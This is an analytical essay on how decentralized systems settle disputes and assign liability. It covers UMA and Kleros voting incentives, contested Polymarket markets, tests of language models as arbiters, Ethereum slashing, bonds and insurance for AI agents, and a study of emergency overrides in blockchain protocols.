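UMA and Kleros both reward people for voting with the majority because neither has a separate record of the truth to check votes against. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever answer seems obvious. When the question is who won a football match, the obvious answer is the true one. A voter who expects the others to give that answer does best by giving it too.

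The payments would support any other answer equally well if voters expected it to win. Suppose a Kleros juror, with the stakes and fees above, concludes from the evidence that the buyer is right but expects the other two jurors to vote for the seller. If they do, voting with them earns $10 and voting honestly loses $50. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) compares such voting to Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants will pick. It notes that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer. A large holder can still announce its vote when votes are sealed.

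Schwartzbach (2020) warns in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* that jurors may also do better by not reading the evidence. Suppose sellers deserve to win 90% of cases, and two of the three jurors always read the evidence and vote correctly. If the third votes for the seller every time without reading, that juror earns $10 in nine cases out of ten and loses $50 in the tenth, an average gain of $4 a case. Reading would earn $10 every time, minus the cost of reading, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $6. If the other two also vote for the seller without reading, sellers win every case and no juror loses money.

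*Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) assumes that jurors care about their pay and not about who wins. It looks for payments that would make the verdict "better than random", a modest target for a court.

That target does matter for contracts that rely on an arbiter, though. Schwartzbach analyses an escrow in which a buyer who claims non-delivery has to bet a sum, λ, on winning the arbitration. The seller can match the bet or give up. If the price is x and the arbiter's error rate is γ, an honest seller will match the bet only if λ is below x(1 − γ)/γ, because above that a wrong verdict is too expensive to risk. A dishonest seller will give up only if λ is above xγ/(1 − γ). For a $100 item and an arbiter who errs in 20% of cases, any bet between $25 and $400 makes honest sellers match it and dishonest ones give up. With 40% errors, the range shrinks to between $67 and $150,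 and at 50% no bet does both.

Nobody seems to know where Kleros falls on that scale. In 2020, Schwartzbach found no empirical study of its error rate. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman report that it had handled more than 1,500 disputes by 2023, or roughly one a day since it opened, while the similar Aragon Court had handled fewer than 50. People do use Kleros, including for escrow and insurance disputes, but these counts don't measure whether its jurors decide correctly. To find out, someone would have to give a sample of old cases to independent experts and compare the verdicts.

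### What Polymarket's traders argued about

Polymarket has a much larger record. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among the 140,582 on the site in October 2025, or 0.4%. A Polymarket spokeswoman quoted in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* put the share of contracts that reach a UMA vote at 0.2%. Kota puts the figure for proposals on UMA's oracle at about 1.5%. The three figures measure different things, since one event can contain several contracts and a first dispute need not lead to a vote.

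Disputes are rare by any of these measures, but they involve a lot of money, and their number has grown. In April 2026, 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume went through the process, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. The best-known cases involve vague wording, late evidence and voters with an interest in the result.

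Some disputes arise from vague wording. In one market with more than $200 million in trading volume, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders said this was plainly a suit, while others objected that he had no tie and that the pieces did not match. Proposers submitted both "Yes" and "No", challengers disputed both, and UMA's voters settled on "No". Traders who had bet on "Yes" accused large token holders of deciding the outcome, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

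Photographs of the jacket were available to everyone, so more evidence would not have helped. The dispute was an example of H. L. A. Hart's problem of doubtful cases, and money depended on the outcome.

The format can also fail when the wording is clear. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title, but the contract allowed only one outcome to be true.

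**Late evidence.** Polymarket traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, before the deadline, but its regulatory filing came out only on 1 June, as The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reported. The market resolved to "No" on 3 June after a UMA vote.

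Two traders who held "Yes" shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in a New York state court on 3 July. They allege that Polymarket added a clarification after the event that changed the question from whether Strategy had sold by 31 May to whether anyone had publicly confirmed a sale by then. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they argue the original rule named information from Strategy as the main source, and that Strategy's filing supplied that information. They want the $1 per share that "Yes" would have paid, among other damages. No ruling appears to have been reported.

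There is a case for a cut-off on evidence. Without one, a market could never safely resolve to "No", because proof of a secret sale might turn up a year later. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, handles the same gap between an event and the news of it by dating each event to the first web report that satisfies the market's rule. But traders who could lose money because of a cut-off need to know about it before they buy, and the plaintiffs say they didn't.

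The defendants are Polymarket's companies and people connected with them, including chief executive Shayne Coplan, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). The token holders who voted are anonymous, and a plaintiff needs an identifiable defendant, so a dispute that began in a token vote has become a contract claim against a company.

**Interested voters.** In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled it as "Yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until the end of April. Schuh writes that one holder with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a headline saying that Polymarket called the vote an "unprecedented" governance attack.

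A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so others must have voted the same way. Some of them may have honestly read the rule differently. But voters who lose tokens for being in the minority also have a reason to follow a large holder, and the result alone does not show which reason they had.

UMA's security rests on the idea that buying enough tokens to force a false result would cost more than anyone could gain from it. But holders who already own enough tokens would not need to buy more. *Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top thirteen more than 65%, enough to meet the threshold for passing a result. It also describes a possible spiral in which a successful attack lowers the token's price, making the next attack cheaper.

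Voters can hold bets on the markets they judge. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, a voter had a stake in the result. Some overlap is natural because people who know UMA well probably found it through Polymarket, and a voter with a bet may still vote honestly. But a judge with a bet on a case would have to step aside, and UMA cannot require this of voters because it cannot tell who owns an address.

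The penalty for voting with the minority does not solve the problem. A voter who risks $1,000 in tokens to win $50,000 on a bet will accept the penalty, and avoids it if enough others vote the same way.

In June 2026, traders argued over a group of markets on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. Trading volume had passed $345 million by 15 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The two governments had just announced a memorandum of understanding that declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" but also committed them to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. The markets' rules excluded temporary agreements, and traders on both sides could find support in the memorandum.

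The market with a 15 June deadline also had a timing problem, because the official signing came on 17 June, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. Under the rule, public announcements by both governments that they had signed would also count. Supporters of "Yes" cited Donald Trump's post that the deal was "now complete" and a confirmation from Iran's security council. Opponents replied that neither announced a signature. On 17 June, Trump told reporters that he would go back to bombing if he didn't like the deal, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent peace. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that more than 99% of the voting power cast so far was for "Yes". The market resolved to "Yes", and losing traders threatened to sue.

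One of those traders, Omer Aganihu, analysed the vote for Ynetnews. By his count, 565 people took part, and seven of them held 50.3% of the votes and all chose "Yes". He also linked at least three wallets that voted "Yes" to bets on "Yes". Ynetnews concluded that seven people had effectively decided the matter, but if the 99% share held until the end, about 98% of the other votes were also for "Yes", which would have won easily without the seven's votes. Most voters may have thought "Yes" was the better reading of the rule, or they may have seen which way the large holders were leaning and followed. Either way, one would expect a near-unanimous vote, because the system pays voters to agree with each other.

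Trading continued during the dispute, so traders could bet on how the voters would read the rule. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, contrasts this with Kalshi, a regulated rival that settles markets under its own rulebook. Kalshi's staff check the outcomes, and an internal committee handles ambiguous cases. Customers have to trust Kalshi, but they know who made the decision. Coplan has called Polymarket's process "messy" and promised fixes. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* describes a planned token that might replace UMA's in disputes. A new token would not by itself stop voters from betting on the questions they decide.

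### Language models as arbiters

A language model has no tokens or bets, although its operator might, and it can read a rule and many news reports in seconds. Wen and colleagues tested whether models could do the voters' job. They asked five models how each of 259 disputed Polymarket markets, all since settled, should resolve. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

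DeepSeek V3.1 did best, matching the final result in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were close behind, and a search version of GPT-4o came last at 71.43%. These models are at least a year old, and current ones might well match the final result more often.

However, a model can agree with UMA and still be wrong. It would gain a point for approving the Ukraine minerals result and lose one for noticing the missing deal. DeepSeek's answers differed from the official result in 27 markets. In each, either the model or the official process was wrong, and the comparison cannot show which.

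The score may also overstate the models' ability for two other reasons. The models were told to ignore later information, but it was still available, so some searches could have turned up the answer. The sample also appears to include markets that never went to a vote, because it covers every disputed market that later resolved, and on Polymarket a first dispute only restarts the process. Some of those first disputes probably arose because a proposer submitted the right answer a few hours too early, and those questions would have been easy to answer later.

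In a second test, Wen and colleagues gave four models only the rules and dates of 1,098 events and asked which had ended in a dispute. Half had, so guessing would get 50% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 57%, DeepSeek got 54%, and the other two did worse than guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes depend mainly on what happens in the world and less on how clear the rules are.

Hart's account suggests that the two are hard to separate. "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit?" looks like a clear question until he turns up in a dark jacket. The rule was vague all along, but the vagueness didn't matter until he wore that particular outfit. If Hart is right, better models may not improve much on this test, because the rule text does not contain the fact that will make it unclear. That would be a problem for any scheme that sorts its rules into safe and doubtful ones before using them.

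Sorting cases after the event looks more promising. Kota gave three models the same search results on 1,189 Kalshi questions and compared their answers with Kalshi's decisions. A vote weighted by each model's confidence got 83.43% right, only one percentage point better than the best model alone. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so there was often no correct majority. Letting them debate lowered the score to about 76%, because confident models with the wrong answer led others to abandon the right one.

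But the models were more accurate when all three gave the same answer with high confidence. This happened on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. The overall score implies that they were right on only about 71% of the rest. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people, which would cut the human workload by nearly half. About a dozen of the automatic settlements would have been wrong, however, and nothing in the models' answers would have flagged them for review. Someone who lost money on one would have had to notice the error and complain.

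## What posted bonds can deter and repay

A smart contract has to rely on people, such as UMA's voters or Kleros's jurors, when nothing on the blockchain shows what happened. Ethereum can penalize validators who contradict themselves without asking anyone to judge, because the offence consists of two signed messages that anyone can read. Proposals for AI agents often include a similar penalty, but usually for offences that are much harder to prove.

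### How slashing works

*Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, describes the rules. In outline:

1. A validator signs two different blocks for the same 12-second slot, or two votes that contradict each other.
2. Anyone who notices can pass the two signed messages to the validator whose turn it is to propose a block. The proposer includes them and earns a small reward.
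3. The other validators check the signatures. If both came from the offender's key, the protocol destroys a small part of the deposit at once (0.0078 ether out of 32) and starts a 36-day removal, during which the deposit slowly shrinks.
4. On day 18 the protocol takes a second penalty, which depends on how many other validators it slashed around the same time.

eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's online guide to Ethereum, gives the formula for the second penalty. If B is the offender's deposit, S the total deposits of validators slashed within 18 days either side, and T all the deposits on the network, the penalty is

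min(B, 3 × S × B / T)

If the slashed validators hold 1% of all deposits, each loses 3% of its own deposit, or 0.96 ether. If they hold a third, the minimum needed to replace a final block, each loses its whole deposit. This makes a successful attack very expensive while keeping the penalty for an isolated mistake small.

The property behind these rules is formally called *accountable safety*. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines it as a requirement that, if the protocol's safety fails, a cryptographic proof must identify at least a set number of offenders, with only a negligible chance of identifying an honest validator. No court could guarantee so low a chance of error, but Ethereum can because the two signatures are themselves the offence, whatever the validator's reason for signing twice.

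*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* proves that if an attacker controls at least half of the resources and honest participants sometimes go offline, no protocol can ensure that an attack is expensive for the attacker without also harming honest participants.

### Who has lost a deposit

*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for blocks. About 81% of the penalties followed within ten slots, or two minutes. Rated's *Slashings*, a running tally with entries as recent as March 2026, lists 573 validators slashed in 151 events. Together they lost about 0.001% of all staked ether.

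Almost all slashings on Ethereum seem to have been accidental, although Ethereum's documentation describes the offences as "very difficult to do accidentally". Edgington writes that, as far as anyone can tell, every slashing except one happened because somebody ran the same key on two machines at once, perhaps to keep a backup running. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that supplies validators with blocks. In September 2025 the protocol slashed about 40 validators in one day, most of them connected to the staking company Ankr, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. Routine maintenance at Ankr triggered one group of penalties. Another group of validators had changed providers two months earlier, and a second copy of their setup was apparently still running.

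Slashing has punished careless administrators far more often than attackers. It may still deter attacks, because if it deterred every attacker, only accidents would be left to punish. But nobody knows how many validators would have attacked without it.

A rule covering only deliberate attacks would have required someone to decide which of the 573 cases were accidents. Ethereum uses the number of simultaneous offences as a rough substitute for intent, so a software bug that made a third of validators sign twice would cost them as much as a conspiracy.

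### Faults that somebody has to judge

EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, lets people who run other services post a bond by pledging ether they have already staked, a practice called restaking. They might promise to pass messages between blockchains correctly, for example, and can lose the pledge if they break that promise. EigenLayer introduced this penalty, called slashing, in April 2025. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains that the people running a service choose which conditions to accept, and that only one service can slash any given part of their pledge.

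Most broken promises do not leave proof as clear as two contradictory signatures. *EIGEN*, EigenLayer's paper on its token, notes that ordinary slashing works only for tasks that Ethereum can verify objectively, and proposes extending it to faults on which any two reasonable observers would agree. EigenLayer's *EIGEN Token Overview* separates these faults from subjective questions, such as whether Paris is the most beautiful city. Observers would probably agree that an AI agent is at fault if it pays a stranger instead of its customer's landlord, but they may well disagree about an agent that buys a share a week before the price falls.

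The current rules leave the problem to each service. According to EigenCloud's *Design Slashing*, a service may slash a bond for any reason and does not have to prove the fault on the blockchain. EigenLayer provides no veto, so the documentation encourages services to add delays during which people can cancel a penalty, and describes a committee that reviews each penalty.

EigenLayer at first destroyed the money it slashed, as Ethereum does. It later let services redirect the money, and Eigen Labs' *Redistribution is Live on Testnet* suggests compensating harmed parties as one use. But EigenCloud warns that a service can then profit from slashing someone wrongly. Destroying a forfeited bond prevents anyone from collecting it through a false accusation, but the money can't then go to a victim.

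### A bond that deters may not compensate

Suppose an operator would save $1,000 by skipping a safety test and expects a 20% chance of getting caught. The bond deters the operator only if the expected loss is larger than the saving. With a bond B, a chance of getting caught p and a gain G, the condition is

p × B > G

Here 0.2 × B has to exceed $1,000, so the bond must be more than $5,000.

To compensate a customer fully, a bond must be at least as large as the harm. If the untested agent loses $50,000 of a customer's money, a $5,000 bond leaves $45,000 unpaid. The bond may have been large enough to deter most operators, but the customer still bears the unpaid loss if an operator takes the risk anyway or an agent fails despite every test.

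In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Once a loss exceeds their assets, any further harm costs them nothing, so they take too little care and do too many risky things. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise have to pay.

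A small bond also gives an operator too little reason to prevent harm if it is the only money a victim can reach. Suppose a better monitoring system costs $3,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50,000 loss from 10% to 2%. It prevents $4,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But an operator with a $5,000 bond and nothing else at stake would save only $400 a year (8% of $5,000) and won't buy it. The system saves the operator money only if the bond is above $37,500. If only one loss in five is discovered, the bond would have to exceed $187,500, almost four times the harm.

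Bonds that large are expensive to hold. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $50,000 bond costs $2,500 a year, and separate bonds for 200 agents tie up $10 million at a cost of $500,000 a year. If each agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50,000 loss, expected losses are $100,000 a year, and the operators could share a $1 million reserve that costs $50,000 a year to hold. The reserve would cover 20 losses in a year, which should be ample unless the agents run on the same model and fail together. A bond can also earn a return while posted, as validators' deposits do, which narrows the difference in cost between separate bonds and a shared reserve.

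The shared reserve has a weaker effect on behaviour, though, because other members pay most of a $50,000 loss that one operator causes, unless the pool charges careless members more.

### Nexus Mutual's claims

Nexus Mutual has run a pool of this general kind since 2019. Members buy cover against their own losses from events such as hacks, so a claimant has to show only that a covered event caused the loss, not that anyone was to blame. These claims should be easier to automate than liability claims, but people have decided them from the start. Nexus Mutual describes its cover as discretionary, with no legal obligation to pay.

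At first, any member of Nexus Mutual could lock some of the mutual's tokens and vote on claims. According to its *Claim Assessment*, a committee of three has decided most claims since November 2025, and two votes are enough to approve a claim. Each assessor has to give reasons, and a claimant who loses can file again with more evidence.

Nexus Mutual's *NMPIP 261* (2025), the proposal that ended open voting, admits that "a handful of expert members" already drove most decisions. Buyers of cover could not tell who these experts were and worried that "random DAO voters" might reject a legitimate claim. Members passed the change with about 341,000 tokens in favour and 9,000 against. The founder, the chief technology officer and the head of risk now assess claims. Claimants know who decides, but all three assessors hold positions at the mutual that would have to pay. Two of them also sit on the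 Advisory Board, which can reverse a vote it considers fraudulent.

Nexus Mutual publishes every decision. Its *Claims paid* lists 218 claims up to October 2026, of which assessors approved 105. That approval rate understates how often genuine claims succeed, because many early claims came from users testing the system, some for less than a dollar. Total payouts had passed $18.5 million by August 2026, according to its *Claims History*, and the mutual paid another $6.1 million in October.

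The list includes 18 claims under MakerDAO cover from the weeks after the zero-bid auctions of March 2020, and the voters rejected all of them. The list doesn't include their reasons, but they may have thought the auctions had worked as designed and the cover was for malfunctioning code. Like the MKR holders who voted against compensating borrowers, they would have shared the cost of paying the claims.

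Assessors sometimes changed their minds. In March 2023 they rejected a $1.12 million claim from Sherlock, a security firm, and six days later approved about $1 million under the same cover. The smaller amount suggests that Sherlock had corrected its claim. An automatic payout system could have accepted the correction only if its designers had let claimants try again.

October's payout, the largest so far, followed a rule that a program could almost apply by itself. The payout was for Neutrl USD, a stablecoin, and Nexus Mutual's terms required the coin's price to stay 10% away from its reference value for seven consecutive days, which a price oracle could check. By contrast, when lenders lost money after the collapse of a firm called Stream Finance, Nexus Mutual had to separate ordinary credit losses, which it does not cover, from losses caused by a failure to sell collateral in time, which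 it does. There were losses of the second kind because the lending markets relied on a fixed price, so the sales never started.

The pool helps only people who bought cover. An attacker took about $3.6 million from Arcadia Finance in July 2025. By early August, the mutual had paid roughly $250,000 of that loss (Mixides, 2025). The mutual received no claims after an exploit at the stablecoin project Resolv. Nexus Mutual's *Resolv Protocol* explains that investors who once held cover on the stablecoin's price had let it lapse because it no longer seemed worth the cost.

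Payouts also vary widely from year to year. In 2025, Nexus Mutual (2026) collected more than $5.7 million in fees and paid out about $370,000. The Neutrl payout alone was larger than that year's fees. Anyone pricing cover for AI agents would have less history to use and might also see several years of low payouts followed by a month of very high ones.

### Making an AI agent pay

A bond influences whoever would otherwise keep the money. An operator who owns the money can test the agent, restrict what it may do or switch to a better model. The effect is weaker when the money belongs to somebody else. In restaking, people can delegate their stake to a company that runs the services. They lose money if the company fails, but can only protect themselves by choosing it carefully. Lido, which stakes ether on other people's behalf, avoids this in one of its programmes by taking the initial penalty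 from the validator operator's bond.

An AI agent takes the loss of a bond into account only if its training or instructions make it do so. The operator could tell it to avoid any action that would forfeit $5,000, or a developer could subtract points for forfeits during training. The agent would then be responding to the instruction or the score, and would behave the same way if the bond did not exist. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly agents react to a stated bond. Even an agent that tried hard to keep its bond could send a thousand times the intended amount by mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did.

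*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents hold their own money and identities on a blockchain. Xu accepts that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way" and that agents have no drive to prosper unless someone specifies one, but still lists the agent's own stake as one of three possible models of liability.

Under the first model, sponsor liability, the human who created or operates the agent pays for all the harm it does. Xu objects that sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit their own liability. Potential victims would probably welcome that control, and the model places the sanction on someone who can respond to it. The model fails if the sponsor can't afford to pay for the harm, or if nobody can find the sponsor. The second problem could be common in Xu's economy, where an agent can create an identity without anyone's approval.

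The second model requires every agent to carry insurance, priced according to its reputation, safety certificates and past record. After paying a victim, the insurer tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Compulsory insurance covers even Shavell's reluctant buyers and pays victims up to the policy limit. But somebody still has to judge claims, and recovering money can be difficult even when the insurer knows who has it. Nexus Mutual paid $2.4 million to members after a hack at the lending service Euler in 2023. Euler then made money available to its users, so some members stood to be paid twice, and the mutual asked for its money back. CoinDesk (2023) reported that four of the nine claimants had repaid, and the mutual's founder, Hugh Karp, said members could hire lawyers to pursue the others.

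In the third model, the agent posts cryptocurrency as a stake, and a bad reputation raises the amount it must post. Xu writes that this makes dangerous behaviour "financially prohibitive". If the operator supplied the stake, the model is sponsor liability capped at the amount of the stake. If the agent earned it, the loss matters to the operator only if the operator could otherwise have withdrawn or used the money. An agent with a bad record could also start again under a new identity and post the lower amount. Requiring every newcomer to post the highest amount would prevent this, but it would be hard on honest ones. Xu also suggests that agents without savings could pledge their reputation as collateral, but taking away an agent's reputation doesn't compensate a victim.

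*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) also uses the loss of a stake as a sanction in an economy of AI agents. In that design, a separate branch verifies the agents' work and can refer it to a "Judicial DAO", so a program alone does not determine fault.

Xu recommends relying on sponsors at first and moving gradually to insurance and stakes. Victims would be safer if insurance and stakes were added to the sponsor's liability instead of replacing it. With a $5,000 stake and $40,000 of insurance, a customer who lost $50,000 would have to pursue the sponsor for only the last $5,000. Without a liable sponsor, the customer would bear that $5,000 loss. In one of Xu's examples, a trading agent that crashes a market, the uncovered losses would run into billions.

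## Who can override the code, how fast and at what cost

Bonds and insurance pay out after the money has gone. Stopping a contract during an attack may save far more, and many blockchain projects have given a person or group the power to do so. This is an override, a human decision that stops, changes or reverses what the code would otherwise do. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) gathered ten years of incidents to find out who makes these decisions, how long they take and how well they work.

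The study sorts overrides on two dimensions, scope (how much the override affects) and authority (who can trigger it). An override can affect a whole network, one asset wherever people hold it, one protocol, one module of a protocol (withdrawals, for example) or particular accounts. It can be triggered by keyholders, a council or a governance vote. Keyholders can act as soon as enough of them sign. A council acts under a mandate from the project, usually with limits on what it may do. In a governance vote, token holders or validators decide together, and the study counts forks in this group.

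| Authority | Example | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | Liqwid, a lending service, let its core team halt its markets with a single signature | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | Radiant Capital's council paused the lending service on three blockchains within two hours of an attack | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance vote | MKR holders restricted swaps between dai and the stablecoin USDC when USDC fell below a dollar in March 2023 | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

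"Success" here is a score from 0 to 100% for how well the override contained the loss, averaged over the cases in each row.

In principle, any authority can intervene narrowly or broadly. The stablecoin issuer Tether can block single addresses without anyone else's approval. In January 2026 it froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company. On some networks, the same kind of freeze requires a vote.

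### Which networks can freeze funds

The study cites a scan of 166 blockchain networks by the security lab of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange (Bybit, 2025). The lab used AI to analyse the networks and had people review the results. Sixteen networks had working functions for freezing users' funds, and another 19 could add them with fairly minor changes, together making up 21% of the networks scanned.

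Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* describes the three methods the scan found for blocking addresses. Some networks write a public list of blocked addresses into their software, some keep a private list in a configuration file, and others store the list in a smart contract. A private list is the most troubling for users, who may learn of it only when a payment fails.

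VeChain, one of the sixteen, objected to being listed. It said that its validators enforce a blocklist the community approved by vote after a theft in 2019, and that no administrator can freeze funds alone. In the grid's terms, VeChain accepted the scope but disputed the authority. The owner of a blocked address cannot spend the money either way, but requiring a vote makes it harder for one person to block an address arbitrarily.

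The scan probably understates how many networks can do this. ForkLog's full list of the 35 networks omits Ethereum, whose participants moved The DAO's stolen ether with a fork in 2016.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, was one of the 19, and five months after the scan it froze some stolen money. Attackers had taken about $292 million from a service called Kelp DAO on 18 April 2026 and moved part of it to Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council can change the network's core contracts with nine of its twelve keys. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), the council added a function that could send a transaction in another address's name, used it to move about 30,766 ether (some $71 million) out of the attacker's address, and then removed the function. It did all this in one transaction, without the attacker's private key.

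Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) told users that only a further governance decision could release the ether. Most people who replied thanked the council. Several also asked it to publish the conditions under which it would use this power again, and one pointed out that nothing in the code restricts the power to recovering stolen funds. The council had used a general ability to rewrite the network's contracts, whose limits were its members' judgment and the need for nine of them to agree.

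### How far the figures can be trusted

Elem and Talmon started with 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026. They excluded 10 economic collapses, such as that of the stablecoin project Terra, and 94 other cases in which no override could have helped, including phishing. The remaining 601 exploits caused losses of $9.6 billion. Somebody used an override in 130 of them, and 52 of those had records good enough to study closely.

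The 130 cases are 22% of the exploits but account for $7.5 billion, or 78% of the losses. People are evidently more willing to override the code when a lot of money is at stake, as they were with The DAO.

The order of the median times is believable even with few cases, because each step down the table adds people who have to be found and persuaded. But the times are measured from the first credible alert, which can come late. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022 went unnoticed for six days, and a fast response after that could not recover much. Sixty to ninety minutes is also a poor guide to how long a council takes when the decision is controversial. The Arbitrum council acted about two days after the Kelp theft. The freeze came at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, and Travers Smith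 report that one member spoke afterwards of "countless hours" of debate.

The keyholders' times probably vary widely too. When the study groups cases by scope, the median is 90 minutes for overrides of accounts and modules and 114 minutes for protocols and networks. Keyholders handled 38 of the 52 cases, so medians that high would be unlikely unless many of them took far longer than half an hour.

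The 87.8% success score for votes is the average of five scores: 100, 73, 100, 66 and 100. Adding one failed vote would lower it to 73%. In at least three of the five cases, something else had already stopped the money from moving: a waiting period at The DAO, and earlier freezes on Gnosis Chain and Sui. Sui's score of 73% is roughly the share of the stolen money that validators had frozen before the vote.

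There is also a selection effect. Nobody organises a vote to recover money that has already disappeared, so those thefts never count against voting. The study acknowledges much of this, and describes the votes' success as closer to recovery than to containment. The table does not show that a project under attack should call a vote.

The 16-point gap between councils and keyholders is weaker evidence than it looks. With only nine council cases, changing one from complete failure to complete success would move the council average by 11 points. The two groups also faced different attacks. If keyholders respond first, they will get more of the attacks that are too quick for anybody to contain, which will lower their average. Nine cases are too few to establish Elem and Talmon's claim that councils are the "sweet spot" between speed and trust, though it may be right.

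Narrow overrides did about as well on average as broad ones, with mean scores of 43.5% for accounts and modules and 40.4% for protocols and networks. The medians were 25.8% and 10.0%, so half of the broad overrides, which can shut out thousands of uninvolved users, scored 10% or less. The study used the breadth of an override as a proxy for the harm to those users, which it did not measure directly.

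Based on these numbers, a project should prefer narrow switches. Cosmos, whose software kit many blockchains use, offers a module that blocks particular kinds of transaction without halting the whole network. But its developers moved the module out of the core kit because it "was never widely adopted".

The study reports that losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few very large values dominate the total, and cites a p-value below 0.001 from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as confirmation. But a p-value that small is evidence against the power law. The test measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the data came from the curve.

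Whatever curve describes the losses, fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits caused about 80% of them. This makes the averages in the table less useful, because they count a $100,000 rescue the same as a $100 million one. An override that failed in nine small attacks but worked in one huge one would score badly even though it was well worth having.

### What an override costs

To compare designs, the study adds up three kinds of cost. For an override design m,

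expected cost(m) = C(m) + Σ p(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)]

where the sum runs over the types of attack h. C is the standing cost of having somebody hold the power, which a project bears even if nobody ever uses it. The probability of an attack is p, the loss per hour is D, and T is the number of hours until somebody contains it. B is the one-off disruption to everyone else when the override takes effect.

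In this example, the response times are the medians above and the other numbers are invented. A lending protocol has a 10% chance each year of one type of attack. Keyholders would contain the attack in half an hour and a council in an hour and a quarter. Intervention by either would cause $1 million of disruption. Users dislike unchecked keyholders, so the keyholders have a standing cost of $500,000 a year, compared with $200,000 for the council.

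| | Attack takes $3 million an hour | Attack takes $6 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | $750,000 | $900,000 |
| Council | $675,000 | $1,050,000 |

The two designs break even at $4 million an hour. At $3 million an hour, for instance, the council is cheaper, at $200,000 + 0.1 × (1.25 × $3 million + $1 million) = $675,000. At $6 million an hour, the council's extra 45 minutes make the keyholders cheaper.

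The formula does not cap losses at the amount the protocol holds. If an attack drains $3 million an hour during a week-long vote, the formula gives a loss of $504 million, even if the protocol holds only $40 million. A designer who used it unchanged would overestimate the danger of slow responses, because an attack stops once there is nothing left to take.

Many exploits also happen too fast to have an hourly damage rate. In the 181 incidents that Zhou and colleagues examined, attackers spread 56% of the attacks over more than one transaction, which left defenders at least some time. The others were over within a single transaction, before anyone could respond. If half of the attacks in the example are like that, both designs lose everything in those attacks, and speed helps only with the other half. This has the same effect on the comparison as halving the damage rate, so the council becomes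 cheaper again at $6 million an hour.

A pause can still help after an instant theft, because other funds may be vulnerable to the same attack. When an attacker drained one of Cork Protocol's markets in May 2025, the team paused the remaining markets within about an hour.

The formula has no term for recovering stolen money. The DAO fork took effect five weeks after the attack, so the formula would treat it as far too slow, yet it scores 100% in the study's own data. Euler, the lending service whose hack led to Nexus Mutual's double-payment problem, had no emergency pause. It lost $197 million and recovered funds by negotiating with the attacker. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that negotiation, lawyers and the police can decide the outcome and that their model leaves them out.

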